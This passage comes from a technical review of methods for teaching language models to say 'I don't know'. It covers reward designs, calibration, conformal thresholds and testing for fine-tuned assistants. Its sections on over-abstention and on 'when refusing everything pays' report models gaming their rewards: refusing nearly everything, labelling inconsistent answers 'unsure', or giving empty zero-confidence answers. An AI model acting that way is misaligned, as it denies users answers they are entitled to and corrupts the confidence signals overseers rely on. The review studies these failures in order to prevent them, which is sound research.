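| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 61 points | 44.9% |

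After Trust-Align training, models correctly abstained more often but attempted far fewer questions. The gap between their abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions didn't change for the smaller model and fell by about 20 points for the larger one. The trained models also declined some questions that weren't hard. Before training, the 3B model scored 43% on the answerable questions it later declined and, by calculation, about 57% on the other answerable questions.

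This comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because the benchmark lets models use their own knowledge and Trust-Align was trained not to. A company could easily create the same mismatch by training a model under one rule and deploying it under another. The results are also only indirect evidence about refusal-aware tuning, because none of the three models was trained with the relabelling procedure.

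Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and attempting answers without improving on it. They base this on the best combinations of abstention and attempts among the other models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, matches Abstain-R1 on correct abstention while attempting 78.7% of answerable questions.

That is a demanding standard for a model with 3 billion parameters. It makes more sense to judge a training method by whether the same model could have done as well with a different prompt or threshold. Abstain-R1 looks better by that standard. Its prompt accounts for most of the gain over the original model, but with the prompt held fixed, training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by under 3 points. A real improvement would be more correct abstention at the same attempt rate, or more attempts at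 the same abstention rate, ideally compared with the original model at several thresholds. Retrieval did better still, raising both rates in 33 of the 40 combinations.

### What later fine-tuning does to the labels

Refusal labels reflect what a model knew when it answered the questions. If a company then teaches it a new product range, the model will have learned the answers to some questions labelled "I don't know", and it may have forgotten some of the answers it was supposed to keep. This is a larger-scale version of the second conflict that Zhu and colleagues describe.

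None of the main experiments above fine-tunes a refusal-trained model on narrow data, so they don't show whether the habit of abstaining would survive. The nearest evidence is the answers-only row in the Llama table. When told it may decline, the original assistant abstained on 33% of MMLU questions and 20% of ARC questions. After fine-tuning on MMLU answers, it never abstained on either. After fine-tuning on TriviaQA answers, its abstention rate fell from 25% to 7% on TriviaQA questions but stayed at 30% on Natural Questions, which suggests that the fine-tuned models also had permission to decline. These models were following an instruction and had no refusal training, but the data that reduced their abstention is the same kind a company would use.

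Refusal training done before narrow fine-tuning may therefore not last. It is safer to teach the new facts first, then ask the resulting model the questions again and base the "I don't know" labels on its answers. Even then, the model may mostly just decline more often, as it did in the repair experiments described earlier, where restoring selected neurons worked better.

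## Can rewards for honest uncertainty bring abstention back?

The "I don't know" labels in refusal-aware tuning can become wrong as training changes what the model knows. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current replies. It caused some of the worst damage described earlier when its rewards gave a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" the same score. When the rewards favor "I don't know" over a wrong answer, small models guess much less, often even on questions unlike those in their training data. But nearly all the evidence comes from trivia, encyclopedia questions and mathematics rather than the kind of data a company would use.

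### A separate score for abstaining

The simplest change is to score an abstention above a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used three scores:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{right answer} \\ 0 & \text{abstention} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

By the earlier calculation, a model trained this way should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

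The team used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of replies to each question and compares every reply with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has two right answers (+1 each), five wrong ones (−1 each) and one abstention (0). The average score is −3/8, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +3/8 and abstaining becomes less likely. If abstentions also scored −1, training would never favor them over wrong answers.

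The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages attached. The prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The table shows Llama's results with retrieved documents. "Others" is the average for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, three question sets Llama wasn't trained on.

| | Right, CRAG | Wrong, CRAG | Abstained, CRAG | Right, others | Wrong, others | Abstained, others |
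|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 49% | 44% | 8% | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 51% | 49% | 0% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Relabelling | 48% | 33% | 19% | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| Reward with two scores | 60% | 40% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Reward with three scores | 57% | 19% | 24% | 40% | 19% | 41% |

The second row adds to the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning destroys abstention. After a single pass of full fine-tuning on the CRAG answers, Llama no longer abstained on any of the four question sets, although the prompt still allowed it. Without documents, its average abstention rate fell from 15% to zero, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 32% to 25%.

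Compared with the two-score reward, the three-score reward reduced wrong answers much more than right ones. On CRAG, wrong answers fell by 20 points and right answers by about 4. On the other sets, wrong answers fell by 32 points and right answers by 9. The model trained with three scores also did not start refusing everything unfamiliar. On grade-school mathematics, it abstained on 3% of problems, compared with 91% for the relabelled model, and got 85% right, slightly more than the original model.

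The main limitation is that the scores fix how cautious the model is. If abstaining earns $a$ instead of 0, answering has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues set $a$ to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which gives confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of CRAG questions. A hospital that wanted a more cautious model would have to train it again. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes training with explicit confidence targets to give finer control over the threshold without a separate decision system.

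### Scoring the stated confidence

Another approach leaves the threshold to the user. In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model always answers, but it also states a probability $q$ that its answer is right. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. They call the method RLCR.

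Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model does best by saying so:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

More generally, if the model states a confidence of $q$ and its chance of being right is $p$, its average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. For any given answer, this is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has a reason to give its best answer.

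The team trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| | Right, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Right, others | ECE, others | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
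| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

For abstention, the rise in AUROC matters more than the fall in ECE. The model rewarded only for right answers put nearly all its confidences above 90%, so a confidence threshold could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the other question sets, answers it gave with 80 to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time. RLCR spread the confidences over the whole scale and made them more informative, but an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still a large error.

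Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. That is true of its unfiltered replies, but a company could hide any answer whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a reward for abstaining, and the model trained with that reward had an AUROC of only 0.61 on HotpotQA. But they told that model never to abstain when they collected its confidences, so the test didn't measure the abstention it had learned and doesn't show which method would abstain better.

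*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a different problem. Users want the system to answer as many questions as possible while keeping errors below some limit, and grading each confidence against a right-or-wrong label doesn't quite serve that goal. The paper's method therefore computes the reward over a set of questions at once. It finds the confidence threshold that meets the limit, then reinforces confidences according to which side of the threshold they fall on.

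### Agreement as a measure of confidence

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, take confidence from how often a model's own answers agree. The model answers each question ten times and adds "sure" or "unsure" each time. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing. If $n_i$ is the size of the group containing answer $i$, then

$$R_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n_i \ge 5 \text{ and the model says "sure"} \\ 1 & \text{if } n_i < 5 \text{ and the model says "unsure"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

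If six answers are Lyon, three are Paris and one is Nice, the Lyon answers earn a reward if marked "sure" and the other four earn one if marked "unsure". Right answers and correct formatting earn separate rewards. An answer marked "unsure" counts as an abstention.

The model was Llama3-8B-Instruct, trained on the ParaRel facts used in the early relabelling experiments. The table gives a combined score for answering questions the original model got right and abstaining on those it got wrong.

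| | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 69.3 | 55.0 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Relabelling | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Agreement reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

Relabelling beat the agreement reward on the training subject but did worse everywhere else, mostly because it made the model decline too many questions. On TriviaQA, the original model got 68% of questions right, compared with 62% for the model trained with the agreement reward and 26% for the one trained on relabelled data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, although on ParaRel even a prompt scored higher than the agreement reward, at 80.2 against 76.6.

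Agreement is only a proxy for correctness, so a model that repeats the same mistake in all ten answers is still rewarded for saying "sure". Rewarding right answers also tends to make a model's samples more alike, as the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts, so agreement might become a weaker sign of correctness with longer training.

### A reward for naming what is missing

An assistant that says only "I don't know" leaves the user to work out why. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for identifying what information is missing. One problem gives an equation for $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. On unanswerable questions like this, a model gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing, as judged by a checking model. On answerable questions, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know"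 scores −1.

The team first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 4,600 example replies, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The table shows results on the team's own test.

| | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
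| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Imitation with more data | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that abstained on 52.2% of them but got 78.6% of the answerable ones right. Putting five examples in the prompt produced most of the gain in abstention. Imitation with more data best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but its accuracy was 10 points lower than Abstain-R1's.

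The test also favors the trained models, because most of it comes from the same collections as the imitation data. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice set the model hadn't seen, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40%, while the share of questions it wrongly declined rose by only 1.5 points. Thakur and colleagues found a similarly modest improvement when they compared the model with its parent on Minecraft questions.

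For a specialised assistant, the bigger concern is that this reward counts a question as answerable even if the model never learned the answer. If the model doesn't know the answer to a question about a rare drug, for example, the reward would subtract 1 for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong guess. The reward teaches a model to spot faulty questions, but it encourages guessing on ordinary questions beyond its knowledge.

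### When refusing everything pays

Rewards for honesty can also make a model abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to check answers, their model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which would have made answering score worse on average than abstaining.

An and Xu saw much the same when they removed the reward for right answers. Their model could then earn the full confidence reward by giving inconsistent answers and labeling each one "unsure". When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, their model declined 36% of them, up from 20%.

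The Brier score has the same weakness when it is the only reward. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero. Adding a reward for right answers prevents this if the reward is large enough. If a right answer earned only 0.5, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.21 = −0.06 by answering honestly, where 0.21 is the expected Brier penalty. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also concludes on theoretical grounds that the weight on correctness must exceed the weight on honest confidence.

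The choice of penalty can also affect whether the model keeps answering. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, puts no upper limit on the penalty, so a fixed reward for right answers can't always outweigh it. In a toy task where the model had to predict which of five random outcomes would come next, training with this score made it refuse nearly every time. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't collapse into refusing, and it got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

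Once a model has collapsed into always or never abstaining, more of the same training may not help. If all the replies in a GRPO group are abstentions, they all score the same, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Abstention as an Action* derives this kind of "abstention trap" from theory. The opposite trap seems just as likely for a model that has memorized contracts and never abstains, since GRPO can't reinforce a reply that never appears. A short round of imitation before reinforcement learning could restore some abstentions, as in Abstain-R1. But a low starting rate of abstention may be enough. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning still raised that model's abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 65%, though it rarely learned to identify what information was missing.

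### Whose knowledge do the labels describe?

Some reward schemes first sort questions into known and unknown, which brings back the problem of outdated labels. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking the original model each training question 256 times and marking the question unknown if every answer was wrong. They then gave abstentions on those questions a reward of 1. The average score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model learns.

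Preference training with DPO did worse on the same measure, scoring −10.1 with a fixed set of examples. Refreshing the examples after each round raised the score to 12.6 in the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth. The three-score reward needs only the correct answers, which it compares with the model's current responses.

The same problem can distort how researchers score a finished model. An and Xu treat every question the original model got wrong as one the trained model should decline. With the agreement reward, Llama's share of right answers on ParaRel rose from 49% to 59%, so it had learned some new facts, but the combined score doesn't count them. That may partly explain why relabelling appeared to win on that set.

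### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a single reward trains a model for both. They first trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with an ordinary reward for correct answers. The average probability the model gave its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which includes only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

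That result depends on how they read the model's confidence. When the model stated its confidence in words, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, and ordinary ECE fell with both methods. Damani and colleagues' results suggest why the findings are mixed. Their ordinary reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points, but raised it on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. Confidence apparently carries over to other subjects more easily than accuracy does, which would be a problem for any specialised model that gets questions from outside its field.

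Ma and colleagues also prove that when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right, the training step that improves accuracy fastest makes calibration worse. This result and the proof that the Brier penalty does not reduce accuracy can both be correct, because the Brier proof is about the best possible model, while this one is about individual training steps.

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to train the two parts of a reply separately. The reasoning and answer earn a reward only for being right. The stated confidence $q$ earns

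$$R_q = -\bigl|\,q - \bigl(\lambda\,\bar c + (1-\lambda)\,c\bigr)\bigr|$$

where $c$ is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $\bar c$ is the share of right answers in the group, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If five of eight answers are right and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. The group average makes the target less noisy than a bare right or wrong.

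The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Qwen3-8B | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Ordinary reward, token confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR was about 1 point less accurate than the ordinary reward when both models had to state a confidence. The gap was almost 4 points when only the RLCR model had to, because stating a confidence lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 3 points. RLCR was further behind on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it got 33% right and the ordinary model 40%, though the test has only 30 problems. On a set of hard programming tasks, the figures were 27% and 32%. In Damani and colleagues' tests, which included Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, RLCR stayed within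 about 1 point of the ordinary reward on the subjects it was trained for.

Separating the rewards doesn't always help. Damani and colleagues trained only the analysis and confidence of a model that had already finished ordinary training. Its ECE on HotpotQA was a respectable 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Training the answers and the confidence together may therefore matter as much as separating their rewards. Ma and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, so their results don't show whether separate rewards help a model recognize facts it never learned.

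### Narrow data and later fine-tuning

The closest test on professional data is in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, which used medical exam questions from MedMCQA. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an adjustable amount. With four options, a blind guess averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so any reward above that makes abstaining better than guessing blindly. However, every exam question has an answer and comes with a key, while questions about a hospital's own records may not.

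None of the studies by Wei, Damani, An, Liang, Ma and their colleagues trained a model for one profession or on a company's own data. Abstain-R1's imitation examples included medical reasoning, but only as one subject among many. All five studies started from general models rather than one that had already lost its abstention to narrow fine-tuning. None fine-tuned the finished model on new material to see whether its honesty lasted. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since one pass of fine-tuning on CRAG answers wiped out the abstention Llama already had, and there is no obvious reason why abstention learned from rewards would be harder to erase.

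Training with these rewards on a narrow subject can also have side effects. One of Damani and colleagues' models was trained on a few hundred worked examples and then on mathematics problems with numerical answers. On other subjects, it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Its accuracy on those subjects was 44%, and adding one line to the prompt raised it to 50%.

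A company could apply the reward after its own fine-tuning, so that no later training undoes the effect. It would then need an automatic way to check answers about its own contracts or patients. If that check rejected too many correct answers, the model could end up refusing almost everything.

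## What should someone deploying a specialised model test and do?

There is no evidence that any of these remedies will work on a particular company's contracts or patient records, so the company has to measure how fine-tuning changed its own model. It can then decide whether the extra right answers are worth the extra wrong ones, and whether a control outside the model could remove some of the errors.

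### A before-and-after test

The basic test puts the same questions to the original assistant and the fine-tuned one. Some questions should have an answer and some shouldn't, both inside the domain and just outside it. For a law firm that has fine-tuned an assistant on its clients' contracts, the four groups might look like this:

| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | The notice period in a contract from the training data | The notice period in a contract with a client who isn't in the data |
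| Just outside | A standard question about contract law | A question about a ruling issued after the model's training data ended |

The missing client should have an ordinary name. The firm can make more unanswerable questions by deleting a necessary fact from answerable ones, as Machcha and colleagues did, but a lawyer should check that each edited question is in fact unanswerable. The bottom row tests for a model that answers everything resembling its training data and refuses the rest, as one of the replay models did.

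Both models should get the same system prompt and the same questions, which should be open-ended because a multiple-choice format can hide a loss of abstention. People should also check a sample of the responses marked as abstentions, since automatic judges tend to mark some that aren't.

The original and fine-tuned models can be compared on accuracy, abstention recall and over-abstention. Over-abstention has to be judged against what each model knows. The original assistant has never seen the firm's contracts, so it is right to decline questions about them, while the fine-tuned one should answer. Asking each model its declined questions again, with instructions to answer, shows which ones it would have got right.

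With 200 unanswerable questions, a recall near 70% is accurate to within about 6 points. A test of that size can detect a collapse, but not a drop of a few points.

### What 1,000 queries might show

Suppose the firm tests both models on 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions. These numbers are invented.

| | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 560 | 680 |
| Answerable, wrong | 100 | 110 |
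| Answerable, abstained | 140 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, wrong | 60 | 190 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 140 | 10 |

Fine-tuning would look excellent on a test with only answerable questions, because it adds 120 right answers and 10 wrong ones. On all 1,000 questions, including the unanswerable ones, errors rise from 160 to 300 and abstention recall falls from 70% to 5%.

Which model is better depends on what an error costs. Count a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and an error as $-k$. The original is worth $560 - 160k$ and the fine-tuned model $680 - 300k$. They are equal when

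$$k = \frac{680-560}{300-160} \approx 0.86$$

The fine-tuned model is worse than the original when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.86 times the credit for a right one. If the penalty is half the credit, the fine-tuned model scores 530 and the original 480. If the penalty is three times the credit, the fine-tuned model scores −220 and the original 80.

An abstention can be worth more or less than zero. If a colleague picks up the declined questions, so that each abstention is worth 0.2, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer falls to 0.49. If customers give up instead, so that each abstention is worth −0.2, it rises to 1.23. The firm should also set different penalties for different questions, because a wrong termination date can do far more damage than a wrong office address.

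This comparison assumes that the fine-tuned model's answers all reach the user. The firm could instead hide its least confident ones. Suppose it withholds 260 answers, which brings the number of abstentions back to 280. The result depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Value if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 560 | 160 | 280 | 400 |
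| Fine-tuned | 680 | 300 | 20 | 380 |
| Fine-tuned, informative confidence | 620 | 100 | 280 | 520 |
| Fine-tuned, uninformative confidence | 500 | 220 | 280 | 280 |

In the third row, the firm gets more right answers and fewer errors than from the original model. In the last row, confidence ranks answers no better than chance, so the withheld answers are a random sample, and the firm would have done better with either model as it was. It is therefore worth checking how well a fine-tuned model's confidence ranks its answers before accepting or rejecting the model.

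### Changing the scale or the ranking

A risk-coverage curve shows this ranking directly. To draw one, the deployer sorts the answers from most to least confident, then plots the error rate among the answers given (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). For example, a model might give four answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong answer is the least confident, the error rates as each answer is added are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average about 6%. If it is the most confident, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%. This average is roughly the area under the curve, so a smaller area means a better ranking.

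Temperature scaling repaired much of the miscalibration after preference training, but it hardly affects this curve. A developer picks the single temperature that gives the highest probability to the known answers for a set of questions. Applying that temperature usually changes the ranking of questions by confidence very little.

*MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical exam questions. It used small BERT-type classifiers, which choose among fixed options and don't write text, so the exact figures may not carry over to chat assistants. The system it proposes combines temperature scaling with averaging over 15 runs, each with a random part of the network switched off. The table shows results for one classifier, PubMedBERT, answering only when its confidence is at least 0.7.

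| | ECE | Area under curve | Questions answered | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.255 | 0.376 | 54% | 57% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.081 | 0.375 | 22% | 72% |
| Full system | 0.023 | 0.392 | 10% | 82% |

Temperature scaling cut the calibration error by two-thirds and left the area under the curve almost unchanged. The answers became more accurate because fewer of them passed the threshold. Raising the threshold on the uncorrected model until it answered 22% of questions would probably have improved accuracy about as much. Recalibration is still useful because a company can set a threshold of 70% and know that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

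Hossain and colleagues consider the system most useful on unfamiliar material. When they tested PubMedBERT on questions from US licensing exams, the uncorrected model gave confident wrong answers to about 21% of the questions they classed as high-severity, while the full system did so for 0.2%. But the full system avoided these errors mainly by rarely answering. At the 0.7 threshold, it answered only about 25 questions, 2.6% of the total, and got 46% of those wrong.

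Confidence was also a poor guide to some faults in the questions. Removing key evidence from 300 questions raised the full system's abstention rate by less than 4 points, and changing a number in the question barely affected the system's confidence. A hospital would need a separate check for a missing body weight or an impossible dose.

Averaging several separately fine-tuned copies improved the ranking. On questions about research abstracts, it reduced the area from 0.371–0.394 to 0.345–0.363 across four classifiers (lower is better). But five copies needed more than six times the memory of one, which would be a lot of memory with a large language model.

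### When better confidence reduces wrong recommendations

A company can also train the model to state confidence that better matches its accuracy. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, did this with MedGemma 4B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about medical images. They had the models answer each training question ten times, then trained them to state a confidence close to the share of those answers that were correct. They also included versions of the questions with the image blacked out, so that confidence would fall when the model lost evidence it needed.

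The team then simulated an assistant that recommends an answer only when its confidence is high enough, using 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 as an illustrative threshold. On the kind of images used in training, MedGemma made a recommendation in about 74 of every 100 cases, and 3 of those were wrong. Without a threshold, about 80 recommendations would have been right and 20 wrong. The threshold removed most of the errors and fewer than 10 of the right answers, because the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.93).

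On the hardest set, wrong recommendations fell from 76 per 100 cases before training to 25 afterwards, but only because the model became less confident overall. The AUROC there was 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If it withheld answers at random, right recommendations would also have fallen, from about 24 to 8. The remaining recommendations were no more reliable than before, though a doctor who has to check each one may still accept losing some right recommendations to get fewer wrong ones.

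A hospital could use the same scores to decide which cases a doctor should review. On the familiar images, a doctor who reviewed every case where MedGemma's confidence was below 3 would see 10.6% of the cases and catch about half of the model's errors.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gave 5% errors on past questions may give more on future ones, partly because of chance. Conformal abstention picks the threshold in a way that allows for this. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, start with $n$ questions with known answers, called the calibration set. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the share of these questions that the system would answer wrongly. An abstention counts as no error. To keep errors below a limit $\alpha$, they choose the lowest threshold for which

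$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may answer at most 49 wrongly, because (49 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 5%. The method works with any confidence score. The team mainly used agreement, asking Google's Gemini Pro to judge how many of its own sampled answers matched. On a dataset with long answers, the system abstained much less with this score than with token probabilities, while still meeting the limit. On short trivia answers, the two scores worked about equally well.

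The guarantee limits the share of all queries that get a wrong answer, so a system that answers only 100 of 1,000 queries and gets 50 of them wrong still meets a 5% limit. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a company using a single set may exceed the limit.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, address both problems. Their method limits the error rate among the answers the system actually gives, and it holds with a chosen probability $1-\delta$. The company lists $K$ thresholds in advance. For each one, it counts the $n$ calibration answers that would pass, takes their error rate $\hat R$, and adds a margin for chance. A threshold qualifies if

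$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha$$

and the company uses the qualifying threshold that lets through the most answers. Suppose it tries 20 thresholds and wants 95% certainty. If 500 answers pass one of them and 10 are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the margin is 7.7 points, so the threshold fails a 5% limit. An exact calculation for proportions, the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives an upper limit of about 4.5%, and the threshold passes.

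If no threshold qualifies, the method can't certify the target with that model and confidence score. The score may rank answers poorly, or there may be too little data. Even with no errors, certifying a 5% limit in this example takes 117 passing answers, and a 1% limit takes almost 600. The paper's printed algorithm tries every observed score as a threshold without adjusting for the number of attempts, and the proof doesn't cover that version. A company should therefore choose its list of thresholds beforehand and keep the $K$ in the formula.

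Both guarantees assume exchangeability: roughly, that the calibration questions and future ones come from the same source, so shuffling them together would make no difference. A change in what users ask can break this assumption. Suppose a system answers 60% of answerable questions, with 3% of those answers wrong, and 10% of unanswerable questions, always wrongly. If 5% of queries are unanswerable, 3.8% of its answers are wrong. If a new product raises the share of unanswerable queries to 30%, 9.5% of its answers are wrong, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

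The calibration set should therefore be a random sample of real queries, including the unanswerable ones. The company has to repeat the calibration after fine-tuning the model again, changing its prompt or giving it to a new group of users. It should also check important groups separately, because an overall error rate of 5% could mean 2% on common diseases and 25% on rare ones.

### Do the facts need to be in the weights?

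Many companies fine-tune a model to teach it new facts, such as their product range. Retrieval is usually a better first choice for this. The company stores its documents in a searchable collection, and the system adds relevant passages to the prompt. The model's weights don't change, so retrieval doesn't train it to stop saying "I don't know". Staff can correct a price by editing one document, and users can check the passage behind an answer.

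Retrieval doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when the documents lack the answer. Still, it greatly increased correct abstention in the Minecraft tests.

Fine-tuning makes more sense for changing the format or tone of answers, or for getting a small, fast model to do one task well. Microsoft (2026) gives similar advice, writing that prompting and retrieval "do not change model behavior" and recommending fine-tuning to change it. That claim is too strong if behavior includes abstention, because a system prompt alone increased abstention in AbstentionBench. It takes little extra work to add a third candidate to the before-and-after test by giving the original assistant the company's documents and an instruction not to guess.

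The two approaches can also work together. Microsoft says elsewhere that fine-tuning can teach a model to use retrieved passages and ignore irrelevant ones. But a model can also lose its willingness to abstain this way, as Llama did when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers with documents in the prompt. The training data should therefore include some questions whose passages don't contain the answer, paired with replies that say so. If the company has to train new facts into the weights, it should also use one of the training-time safeguards, such as SEAT.

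### Advice from the fine-tuning services

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns against too many abstentions in the training data. If 60% of the example replies say "I cannot answer this" but only 5% should in deployment, the model will probably refuse too often. By the same reasoning, a dataset with no abstentions is a poor match for a job where 5% of questions should get one. The abstentions also have to be on questions the model can't answer.

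The guide also advises developers to include all the information needed for the reply in each example, because the model may otherwise learn to make things up. This is a reason to include the source passage in examples instead of using only questions and answers.

OpenAI also suggests putting the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning into every training example. If those instructions say to abstain when unsure, but every example gives an answer, the model may learn to ignore them. Some examples need to show the model abstaining when unsure.

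Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* says that training examples should match the traffic a company expects. Taken literally, that would include unanswerable questions, though the guide doesn't mention "I don't know" examples. It recommends starting with 100 examples, so a company that expects 5% of its questions to be unanswerable would include only five abstentions, probably too few to teach the model when to abstain.

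OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that tasks used for training with rewards should be "guess-proof", for example by having open questions instead of multiple-choice ones. This makes lucky guesses rarer, but the deployer still has to score wrong answers below "I don't know".

OpenAI also advises developers to set up their tests before they invest in fine-tuning. Developers should keep those tests somewhere they control because, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's platform for running evaluations was due to shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI also closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working only until OpenAI retires the models they are built on.

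Companies that rely on these models will eventually have to move to another one, which may abstain more or less often. OpenAI recommends running representative requests through both models before switching. Those requests should include the unanswerable questions from the original test, and any confidence threshold will need recalibrating for the new model.
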